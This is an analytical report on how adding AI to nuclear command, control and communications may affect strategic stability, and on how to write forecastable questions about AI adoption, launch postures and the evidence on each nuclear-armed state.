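# Forecasting Strategic Stability as AI Enters Nuclear Command and Control

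## What strategic stability is and how nuclear command and control works

Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up their forces. The idea comes from the Cold War, when American strategists tried to explain why two hostile states, each able to destroy the other, might not use their weapons. Stability depends on both the weapons and the systems used to control them. These systems, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), consist of the sensors, command posts, radio links, procedures and people that warn a government of attack, help it decide how to respond and carry its orders to the forces. Nuclear-armed states are now adding artificial intelligence to parts of NC3, and analysts disagree about whether this makes nuclear war more or less likely.

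### Deterrence and two kinds of stability

A state deters an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Nuclear deterrence works mainly through the threat of punishment, which isn't credible if a first strike can destroy the means of carrying it out. States therefore need a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. They protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks, burying them in hardened silos, or keeping bombers ready to take off. They also need command and control that survives, because a submarine that can't receive an order doesn't deter an attack. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of the American system, credits Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* and Bernard Brodie's work a year later with making command and control central to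 this reasoning.

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. In a simple model, a leader expects to lose F in a war that his own side starts and a larger amount, S, in a war that the enemy starts, and he believes with probability p that the enemy is about to attack. His expected loss is pS if he waits and F if he strikes, so striking is better only if p is greater than F/S. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, striking first barely reduces his losses, so F/S is close to 1 and he would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking made sense. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's missiles, F/S might fall to 0.3, and striking would make sense if he thought the chance of an attack was more than 30 percent. A new technology can therefore damage crisis stability by making forces easier to destroy, which lowers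 F/S, or by causing false alarms, which raise p.

Arms-race stability means that neither side has much reason to build more weapons, because they would bring no advantage and the other side could safely ignore them. Either kind of stability can exist without the other. Rivals who compete to build more submarines are in an arms race, but each new submarine makes a first strike less attractive. A treaty could freeze the number of missiles on both sides while crises grew more dangerous. This could happen if each missile sat in a silo and carried several warheads, because one attacking missile could then destroy several of the defender's.

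The classic theory assumes that leaders calculate rationally. The introduction to a scholarly roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines stability as a state of mutual deterrence in which rivals have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. But it also argues that behavioural research makes the definition's assumption of rationality untenable, especially for leaders who are short of time. If that is right, the inequality above describes leaders' incentives but is a poor predictor of what they will do when frightened.

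Governments disagree about what strategic stability covers. In May 2025 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement on global strategic stability. According to Civic IDEA's *China and Russia vow to respond to the “US military threat” jointly*, its complaints went far beyond first-strike incentives and covered American alliances, forward-deployed strategic weapons, missile defence, the militarisation of space, and nuclear sharing with allies. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported the charge that Washington was seeking "absolute strategic security" in breach of "equal and indivisible security", the principle that no state should make itself safer at another's expense. On that reading, a new alliance can reduce strategic stability without affecting anyone's ability to retaliate. American academics use the term much more narrowly. When Putin and Xi met Donald Trump in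 Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, all three committed to "maintaining strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), but they did not define the phrase.

### From a warning to a launch

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which he exercises it (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The system has to meet two conflicting demands: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. The American system is the best documented, and its steps in a large missile attack are as follows.

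Infrared satellites detect a missile launch first, from the heat of the rocket motors. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States then track the missiles. The United States requires evidence from both, because heat sensors and radar work on different physical principles and are unlikely to make the same mistake. The Pentagon reinforced this rule after false warnings in 1979 and 1980. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) assess the data. During the Cold War, the United States kept this job separate from the command that would carry out a strike, to reduce the chance of an automatic or accidental launch.

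If the signs of an attack grow stronger, officers hold a series of secure conferences that connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase of strike options, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on his person. Staff at the Pentagon's command centre turn his decision into a short encrypted order and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submarines under water. Crews check the order against sealed codes, and no one can complete a launch alone.

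All of this has to fit inside the flight time of the incoming missiles. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles from submarines or nearby territory. Figures for the separate stages are scarcer. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, cite a US Defense Department estimate that China's new warning system can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The late Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, estimated that missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after a president's decision, and that submarines would take about fifteen minutes to launch theirs.

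Those numbers give a rough estimate of how long the president has to decide. Detection and alert take about four minutes, and sending the order and launching take about five. Assuming another six minutes to assess the data and get everyone on the line, these steps take 15 minutes regardless of the missile's flight time. The president therefore has 15 minutes to decide if the flight takes 30 minutes, and none if it takes 15. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

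Time matters this much only to a government that wants the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack and before the warheads land. Launching on warning lets silo-based missiles escape destruction, but the decision rests entirely on the sensors and the people reading them, and nobody can recall or disable a ballistic missile in flight. A government that waits until after impact doesn't have to rely on warning sensors, because nuclear explosions on its soil confirm the attack, but it needs forces, leaders and radio links that survive. Hays distinguishes launching on unambiguous warning, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack, and notes that the United States keeps all three options open and leaves adversaries to guess which it would choose. For decades China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which suited a plan to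 retaliate after impact. Since 2022 the U.S. Defense Department has assessed that China is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability close to launch on warning, although Beijing restated in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

### Old automation and new software

If a country waits to retaliate, the attack may kill its leader or cut its communication links before anyone gives an order. The Soviet Union addressed this problem with Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s and that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's 2009 history, describes how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. If the system then lost contact with the General Staff and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire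 command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no crew, but the leadership did not adopt it. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty.

Perimeter's defenders argued that it made the world safer because a leader sure of retaliation, even after his own death, could wait out an ambiguous warning. That argument is sound only if the sensors and the switch never fail together. The system was also secret, so it did little to deter anyone during the Cold War.

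Computers had entered the warning side much earlier. In the early 1950s the United States began building SAGE, an air-defence network that used computers to combine radar data. The country added ballistic missile radars from 1957 and infrared warning satellites by 1970. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation has been integral to nuclear operations for decades. The kind of software is new, and it fails in different ways from the older kind.

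Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote, such as to raise an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set value and moves along a ballistic path. Missile warning relies on this kind of software, with human operators checking the result. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can test the software and trace an error to its cause. It fails when something happens that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, or when somebody gives it bad data, which it processes as if it were correct.

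Machine learning replaces written rules with patterns that a program extracts from examples. Deep learning, its most powerful form, passes data through many layers of computing units and is good at recognising objects in images or signals in noise. Engineers don't specify these patterns and often can't state them. Such a system fails when reality differs from its examples, and may give no outward sign of trouble. Nuclear crises are close to the worst case for training such a system, because so few have occurred. Developers can fill the gap with simulations and wargames, but the system learns the developers' assumptions about how a war would begin. An adversary can also tamper with the data. Kristensen and Korda assume that machine learning in NC3 currently serves mostly support functions such as maintenance and training.

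Language models are deep-learning systems, trained on huge quantities of text, that can produce summaries, translations, analysis and advice. They characteristically fail by making fluent false statements, usually called hallucinations, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. Shanahan, a retired general who writes on military AI, judged in September 2025 that even the most advanced models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, though more in brittleness than in skew or opacity. Better models still have no record of past nuclear wars to learn from, and an officer with four minutes to act still cannot inspect the reasoning behind a paragraph. A second sensor can contradict a false track produced by a faulty radar rule, but there may be no comparable check on a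 faulty summary that reads as a plausible opinion.

### Nine arsenals and no treaty

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The estimates below are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026, made for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

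| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones, but the usable stockpile grew by about 130 in a year. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Decision times measured in minutes apply most directly to these warheads. The figures are less certain than they look. The head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, some 200 more than the table shows,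 and North Korea may have produced enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads.

These figures are also becoming less certain. New START, the 2010 treaty that held Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles each, expired on 5 February 2026, ending the official data that the two sides declared under it. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* notes that this left Moscow and Washington without a formal arms control treaty for the first time since the 1970s. A few older agreements on avoiding accidents and misreadings survive, but none of them limits weapons. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that would have run out in August.

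Each government wants a different successor. Washington insists on including China. Moscow says it cannot ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Beijing wants deep Russian and American cuts before it accepts limits of its own. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the Shenzhen summit produced a pledge of dialogue but no arms control agreement. France plans a larger arsenal, and Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

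### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, two words that people often use interchangeably. A risk has a probability that someone can calculate or measure, such as the chance that a die shows six or the share of houses that burn down in a year. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations where no such probability exists because there is no set of similar cases to count.

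Only some events in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) happen often enough to measure. Engineers can measure how often a radar mistakes a satellite for a missile because the radar runs all day and every error leaves a record. There is no comparable record of how often a president will order a launch on a machine's advice. The history of nuclear war is also too short to estimate the risk precisely. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. If the annual probability were constant at 3.8 percent, there would still be a one in twenty chance of 77 years without such a war, and an almost 70 percent chance of one in the next thirty years. The same record is also consistent with an annual probability of one in a million. These calculations assume the risk is the same every year, which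 new software, a growing Chinese arsenal and the end of New START put in doubt.

Some statisticians reject Knight's division. They argue that a probability is a degree of belief, which a thoughtful person can always state and revise as evidence arrives. Such probabilities can be tested by checking whether events happen about as often as forecasters say they will. This works for events that resolve within months or a few years. It does not work for a first nuclear exchange, because there are no outcomes to score, and nobody can yet write a forecasting question about what Shanahan calls the "unknown unknowns" of AI in nuclear command. Analysts can therefore count failures where failures are frequent, and ask forecasters with tested track records for probabilities where questions resolve soon enough to check. For other events, wargames and scenarios can show how a crisis might unfold, but not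 how likely it is.

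## Choosing a question that can be forecast

Nobody can usefully forecast whether strategic stability will hold in 2030, because the answer can't be checked then. Stability consists of incentives, which leave no public record. A year without war doesn't show that the incentives to strike were weak, since a dangerous standoff can also end without war by luck. will_aldred (2024), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, posed a question there about nuclear deterrence five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Whoever settles a question like that has to replace deterrence with something observable, and the forecast is then about the replacement, so it is better to choose the replacement at the start.

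### Events, postures and technical facts

A forecast could be about events, such as an alert or a detonation; postures, such as launch on warning; or technical facts, such as whether NC3 contains a neural network.

A detonation is the easiest of these to recognise and the closest to what people fear, but its rarity makes forecasts hard to test. Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports that experts gave a median 5 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, while superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 1 percent. If 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, the experts will have given that outcome a 95 percent chance and the superforecasters 99 percent, so it will be almost no evidence of which group was right.

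Alerts happen more often but are harder to interpret. On 27 February 2022 Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher state of readiness. The next day an American official said he had seen no noticeable "muscle movements" as a result, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). A question about a Russian alert could fairly resolve Yes because Putin gave the order, or No because the official saw no change in the forces. An alert can also improve stability, for instance when bombers leave a vulnerable base and become harder to destroy.

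Postures directly affect the incentive to strike first, and governments often publish them, but practice can differ from the published posture. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear-armed state until its tests of 1998, so for 24 years a question about its capability had a different answer from a question about its declared status. Some posture questions depend entirely on a document. In Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021), 41 forecasters put a 78 percent chance on the next American policy review reserving decisions on nuclear use for humans. The question resolved Yes on 27 October 2022, although the review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to those decisions, which is a slightly weaker commitment than the one in the question. A follow-up question would have been even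 harder to resolve, because Washington published no review in 2025 (Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*).

Technical facts give the earliest warning, since the software has to change before it can affect a crisis, but they are also the easiest to keep secret. Anyone who forecasts adoption still needs a separate argument about whether it helps or harms stability. A neural network that removes noise from radar data might prevent a false alarm, while one that picks targets faster might frighten the other side into moving first.

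One way to choose among the candidates is to compare how often they change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, studied forecasts of up to 25 years, using variables that change in between 5 and 25 percent of cases over 25 years. Below that range, a forecaster can score well by always predicting no change. Nuclear postures probably fall within the range, but detonations in war do not.

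### The parts of a usable question

A usable question has a precise event, a deadline, a source that settles it and a rule for disputed cases. Tetlock and colleagues check the wording with a "clairvoyance test", which requires that a clairvoyant who could see the whole future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. They concede that the phrase "formally declared nuclear power" could fail this test.

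Making an event precise often means setting an arbitrary threshold. For its 2022 questions, Metaculus defined a full-scale nuclear exchange as at least 200 warheads, with the United States and Russia each launching at least 100, and acknowledged that the number was arbitrary. This does no harm if everyone knows the threshold in advance, but the question would resolve No for a war with 150 warheads, so anyone who quotes the forecast should also quote the definition.

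The answer to a forecasting question can depend on its deadline. In March 2022 the same forecasters gave about a one in three chance that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus before 2023. The year ended with no announced transfer, but in June 2023 Putin said that the first warheads had arrived. Forecasters who had understood Russian intentions correctly but expected the transfer six months too early scored as if they had been wrong.

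The source used to resolve a question matters most when governments publish different things. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, Chinese state media and the Kremlin published the three leaders' declaration on the day of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, while the White House had released no document. If someone had asked whether Washington would commit to strategic stability by that date, the answer would have depended on whether a text published only by the Chinese and Russian sides counted as an American commitment.

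Even a question that meets all these conditions can give a poor result if the answer scale is too coarse. Tetlock's forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and had to round anything below 5 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero. Metaculus accepted nothing below 1 percent on most of its 2022 questions, so it had to treat every answer of 1 percent as "1 percent or less". Questions about rare events need a scale fine enough to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

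Forecasters can score a conditional question only if its condition comes true, which limits its use for tying a stand-in back to stability. Metaculus' *If the U.S. detonates a nuclear weapon offensively as a first use* (2024) covers whether China would already have renounced its no-first-use policy in that event. Twelve forecasters gave probabilities from 3.4 to 87 percent, with a median of 50 percent, so the combined forecast provides almost no information.

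### The 2022 study of neural networks in nuclear command

The most careful attempt to apply these rules to AI in nuclear command dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote the questions with the forecasting site Metaculus, and a panel drawn from the most accurate 2 percent of the site's forecasters answered them. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker et al., 2022) reports the median forecasts.

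| Question | What settles it | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network in NC3 by 1 January 2028 | Credible public reporting by 1 January 2038 | US 20%, China 15% |
| Armed unmanned naval vessel in service, outside tests and exercises | Credible public reporting | US September 2025, China May 2026 |
| China's share of high-impact AI papers in 2027 | OECD data | 30% (about 24% in 2021) |
| Chinese military action in contested territory with at least five deaths, before 2028 | Credible public reporting | 27% |
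| US-China air or sea incident with military casualties, before 2028 | Credible public reporting | 19% |
| China abandons no first use by 2028 | Formal Chinese statement, not retracted within a week | 5% |
| Chinese nuclear test by 2028 | Arms Control Association's tally | 8% |

The rules for disputed cases are unusually thorough. A Chinese first strike would count as abandoning no first use unless strong evidence showed it was not deliberate. Even so, the forecasters argued at length over whether the 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley would have counted as Chinese action in contested territory. Public evidence did not establish exactly where the clash took place or whether China had crossed the line of control.

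For the neural-network question, a network counted only if it was an essential component in at least one of eight functions: planning or optimising missile trajectories; selecting, prioritising or optimising targets; removing noise from signals, modulating signals, or resisting jamming. Use in wargames did not count. The forecasters gave a lower answer for China than for the United States, even though they thought China was more likely to adopt such a network, since it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems to work around.

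One forecaster's figures explain why. A Yes requires two things: the country must adopt the network, and the public must find out.

P(Yes) = P(adoption) × P(disclosure, given adoption)

For the United States, this forecaster estimated 60 percent for adoption and 35 percent for disclosure, which gives a combined probability of 21 percent. For China, the estimates were 70 percent and 15 percent, which gives 10.5 percent. The forecaster thought China was more likely to adopt, yet its combined probability was half that of the United States. Reading the published 20 and 15 percent as the probabilities of adoption would therefore understate adoption for both countries and put them in the wrong order.

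Dividing the published medians by this forecaster's disclosure figures does not recover the group's view of adoption. It gives 57 percent (20/35) for the United States but 100 percent (15/15) for China, which nobody believed. The middle forecaster must have expected more Chinese disclosure than this one did, and the report gives no group figure for disclosure. Future studies should collect and publish every forecaster's estimates of both adoption and disclosure, although only the product of the two can be scored.

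By the same figures, silence would prove little. If nothing has come out about either country by 2038, the chance that the United States had a hidden network in place by 2028 falls from 60 percent to 0.39/0.79, or 49 percent, and the chance for China falls from 70 percent to 0.595/0.895, or 66 percent. The United States also publishes far more about AI in its nuclear forces than China does, according to Saalman, so any question that rests on public evidence will tend to make the more open country look more reckless.

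Most of the study's questions run until the start of 2028, so those cannot have resolved No yet. China kept its no-first-use policy in its November 2025 white paper. The median dates for armed unmanned vessels have passed, but that question can resolve Yes only with a credible report of an armed vessel on a real mission. The neural-network question appears to still be open. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning in November 2026 as semi-automated, with the military exploring AI.

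### When the terms are vague

Public reports can settle a question only if they use the question's terms, and on this subject they rarely do. In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* described AI as increasingly integrated into the systems that predict launches. The same month, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from progress in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Saalman's survey of American nuclear and nuclear-related systems includes bomber maintenance and the national laboratories' use of OpenAI models. A forecaster asked whether the United States has "integrated AI into its nuclear systems" could answer Yes today using Saalman's list and No using Scharre and Depp's description.

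Wehsener and colleagues avoided much of this by naming a type of software and a list of functions, but a narrow definition has drawbacks too. A neural network that summarised warning data for a commander, such as a language model, could affect his decision more than one that cleans up a radio signal, but summarising is not among the eight functions. The word "essential" is also unclear, because the rules allow an older system to check the network's output, and it's debatable whether a component with a working backup is essential.

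Some real systems are borderline cases. C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, described a Northrop Grumman tool that uses machine learning to sort false missile tracks from real ones. Discarding false tracks resembles removing noise, but an engineer might call it classification, and machine learning does not always involve a neural network. In September 2025, the Space Force's Space Operations Command accepted new software for processing missile-warning data and said it improved speed and accuracy. Either a neural network or well-written conventional code could produce such gains. An American system may therefore already meet the conditions for Yes, even if nobody outside the programme can show it.

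### Short horizons

Forecasters are comfortable with five-year periods, but these are short for nuclear systems, which stay in service for decades. A low five-year probability can make a risk look small even if it becomes large over a longer period. If an event has a 20 percent chance in each five-year period, the chance is 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over twenty-five. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people whose first answer was 10 percent or more didn't raise their later answers as much as this arithmetic requires.

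In the same study, forecast errors grew with the time horizon, 2.5 times faster for questions about borders than for questions about nuclear proliferation. AI adoption is also unlikely to proceed at a constant rate, so scaling up a five-year figure to a longer period may give an estimate that is too high or too low. A reasonable compromise is to ask the same question for several dates, score the early forecasts, and use those scores to decide how much to trust the later ones.

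### A bad question and its repair

*Will the People's Republic of China switch to a 'launch on warning'* is a question from a play-money prediction market, where the price implied a 39 percent chance. The deadline is 2028 in the title but "before 2027" in the rules, so a change in mid-2027 would count under the title but not under the rules. The phrase "adopts a 'launch on warning' doctrine" is a bigger problem because Beijing has announced no such doctrine, so two honest judges could disagree over whether the Pentagon's assessment of China's "early warning counterstrike" plans is enough for a Yes.

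| Part | Original | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Event | China "adopts a 'launch on warning' doctrine" | The source states, as a present fact, that China keeps some nuclear missiles ready in peacetime to launch after warning and before impact |
| Deadline | 2028 in the title, 2027 in the rules | Any edition published from 1 January 2027 to 31 March 2030 |
| Source | Unclear whose statement counts | The public version of the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military |
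| Disputed cases | The ability to shift in a crisis does not count unless China actually shifts | "Is developing", "seeks" and "could" do not count; if no edition appears, the question is void; three judges named in advance decide anything else by majority |

The deadline is in March because the 2025 edition came out on 23 December, and a year-end deadline could exclude an edition published a few days into January.

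The repaired question resolves on what the Pentagon publishes about China, and the Pentagon can be wrong. It might miss a real change, or misread an exercise and report a change that has not happened. If a is the chance that China makes the change, d the chance that the Pentagon reports the change if it happens, and f the chance that the Pentagon reports it if it does not, the probability of a Yes is ad + (1 − a)f. With a at 50 percent, d at 60 percent and f at 10 percent, that probability is 35 percent. A forecaster who reports only the 35 percent leaves out the 50 percent chance of the change itself, which is the number a planner needs.

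## Establishing where AI is used and what states have promised

To estimate the chance that a state will put AI into its nuclear command, a forecaster first has to know how much AI is already there. Governments disclose little, so the safest approach is to grade the evidence for each NC3 function separately.

Most of the public evidence falls into four grades. An official statement shows what a government wants others to believe, and it deserves most weight when it contains an awkward admission. A budget line or contract shows that somebody paid for a product, but the product may since have failed or never left the laboratory. Technical literature, including press reports of research, shows what engineers are trying to do. Inference fills the remaining gaps, for example that a country with machine learning in its air-defence radars probably wants it in its missile-warning radars too.

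Whether NC3 already contains AI depends on which software counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop at which 30 officials, academics and policy specialists broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the system, mainly early warning and signals processing. Its example is "classic AI", rule-based software that combines data from several command centres for tactical warning. According to the paper, the United States is likely exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether the country is considering generative AI, which includes language models. The use of rule-based AI is therefore fairly well established, while the use of machine learning remains an open question for forecasters.

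### The functions one by one

In missile warning, the public evidence for the United States supports little beyond rule-based data fusion. The workshop's participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses because they had that kind of software in mind. A year later the federation held a larger meeting, where participants thought that using AI to merge data from early-warning sites might raise the risk of an accident, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The evidence for China comes from technical literature. Saalman's February 2026 comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that a state missile manufacturer began work by 2015 on deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the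 course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to the target. Neither item shows that a Chinese warning centre runs such software today.

AI has advanced much further in intelligence fusion, the work of combining images, intercepts and reports into one picture. Scharre and Depp's June 2026 assessment lists intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's main uses of AI, along with planning, operations and office work, and mentions its use in Iran. The evidence for China consists largely of contracts. In 2020 its military and its state space company ordered software for satellites to analyse images and fuse data from several sources on board. By 2022 an AI-equipped Chinese satellite had tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Saalman dates that episode to May 2022, but the article she cites for it appeared in April, so her date must be wrong. The Strategic Support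 Force, which placed many of the contracts, ceased to exist in 2024, and the public record doesn't show which systems its successors kept.

Planning covers the war plans and strike options officers prepare in advance, and the advice they give in a crisis. The best evidence comes from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that new engineering tools could help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The US had therefore probably not yet adopted AI in that architecture. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in summer 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, but this could describe almost any level of adoption. In China, the army has bought a machine-learning platform for decision-making, and military researchers have connected an experimental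 system to commercial language models. Saalman reports no use of either for nuclear planning.

AI use in communications is even harder to assess. The US Air Force's nuclear weapons centre lists several systems that could use AI, including very-low-frequency receivers, terminals for bomber crews and the voice conferences that connect the president with his commanders. Saalman rightly reads this as a list of possibilities. She also includes a transportable unit for the B-52 bomber that combines a 5G network, cloud computing and a satellite link, hardened against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Most of that equipment would work without AI.

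Cyber defence is the exception to the slow adoption that Scharre and Depp describe. This is unsurprising, since commercial security products have used machine learning for years. China's Strategic Support Force reportedly ordered an AI platform for detecting cyber threats in November 2020, but nothing in the contract links the platform to nuclear networks.

Official sources document AI use most fully in maintenance and weapons research, the areas that worry specialists least. The US agency that looks after the country's warheads published an AI strategy in March 2024, covering materials, simulation, manufacturing and the monitoring of ageing weapons. The country's national laboratories also planned to give as many as 15,000 of their researchers access to OpenAI's models, according to an announcement the company made in January 2025. Drones collect data on the surface of B-52s so that crews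 can find damage sooner. China's weapons laboratory has published work on deep learning, including its use in simulating debris from very-high-speed impacts.

No public evidence shows that any state has given machine learning the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Governments have said more about launch authority than about any other function, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the American Trident missile, and judges that the guidance of the land-based Minuteman III doesn't learn or adapt. China's published discussions of AI don't mention its in-service submarine missiles either.

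### Russia and the six smaller arsenals

SIPRI's comparison covers China, India and the United States but omits Russia, which has the largest arsenal. The best-documented Russian automation in nuclear command is still Perimeter, which is rule-based and keeps a human crew. Poseidon, the nuclear-powered underwater drone that Putin announced in 2018, must steer itself for long periods because radio barely penetrates deep water, though navigation alone doesn't require machine learning. Everything else about Russia's use of AI in its nuclear forces is inferred from its conventional forces, so a forecaster should assign a wide range of probabilities to that use instead of assuming that a lack of public evidence means there is none.

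India's official documents do not address the use of AI with nuclear weapons. A July 2022 defence ministry report on military AI covers autonomous weapons, command systems and logistics but never uses the word "nuclear", and Indian diplomats declined to discuss the connection when Saalman raised it. There is some evidence of AI use in related areas. The director of an Indian missile laboratory said in 2025 that AI was helping to streamline production of the Agni and Prithvi missiles. India's French-built Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have an AI accelerator that processes images up to 100 times faster than earlier models.

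Britain and France have promised human control but disclosed little about their software. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot openly describe how it commands them. There is almost no public evidence on Pakistan. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 under which its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command. The law doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under standing orders. Standing orders would be technically much easier to implement.

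### Where NC3 ends

To make such an inventory, an analyst must be able to tell what belongs to NC3. The American network contains more than 200 acquisition programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and draws on many others that belong to conventional forces or intelligence agencies. These forces and agencies adopt AI faster because they can tolerate more mistakes and have newer systems. The federation's workshop found that much of American NC3 is too old to run AI in operations. This is a large part of why nuclear AI is, as Scharre and Depp describe it, taking a back seat in a department whose January 2026 strategy is "AI-first".

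Suppose a satellite programme bought for conventional targeting starts using a neural network to flag unusual movements of missile launchers. An intelligence agency's language model summarises the alerts in a paragraph, which an officer reads aloud in a conference with the president. Machine learning has then influenced what the president believes about an attack, even though no software inside NC3 has changed.

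The way China organises its forces creates a similar path. According to an American study of Chinese nuclear command that Saalman draws on, warning data goes to joint theatre command posts for analysis, while launch orders would probably pass directly from the Central Military Commission in Beijing to the launch units. The theatre posts also run conventional campaigns, and AI adopted for those campaigns could affect how they analyse warning data without being part of the launch chain. A Chinese official could then truthfully deny that AI had any role in launching nuclear weapons.

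Analysts call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, so that an attack on one threatens the other. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck bombers at Russian air bases. Ukraine had a conventional reason to destroy them, since Russia was using such aircraft to fire conventional missiles at its cities, but the same bombers belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Adversaries' use of AI can increase this exposure. Correll warned in August 2026 that AI may help adversaries improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026). An adversary might use AI to break into a shared communications network only for conventional secrets, and the victim would have little time to establish that.

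AI added to dual-capable weapons for conventional missions also becomes available for nuclear ones, which further blurs the boundary between the two. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Saalman expects AI pattern recognition to improve its ability to hit moving ships. The United States plans to fit B-52s with sensor pods that use AI. Chinese analysts also worry that better American reconnaissance will expose China's mobile missiles.

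A forecaster therefore needs two estimates for each country, one for AI inside the formal NC3 system and a higher one for AI in anything that informs a nuclear decision.

### What governments have promised

The American commitment is the most detailed. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it, so the promise also covers the warning and intelligence the president relies on. The Trump administration has neither repeated nor explicitly overturned the review, though Cotton used the same wording in his 2025 testimony. A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control.

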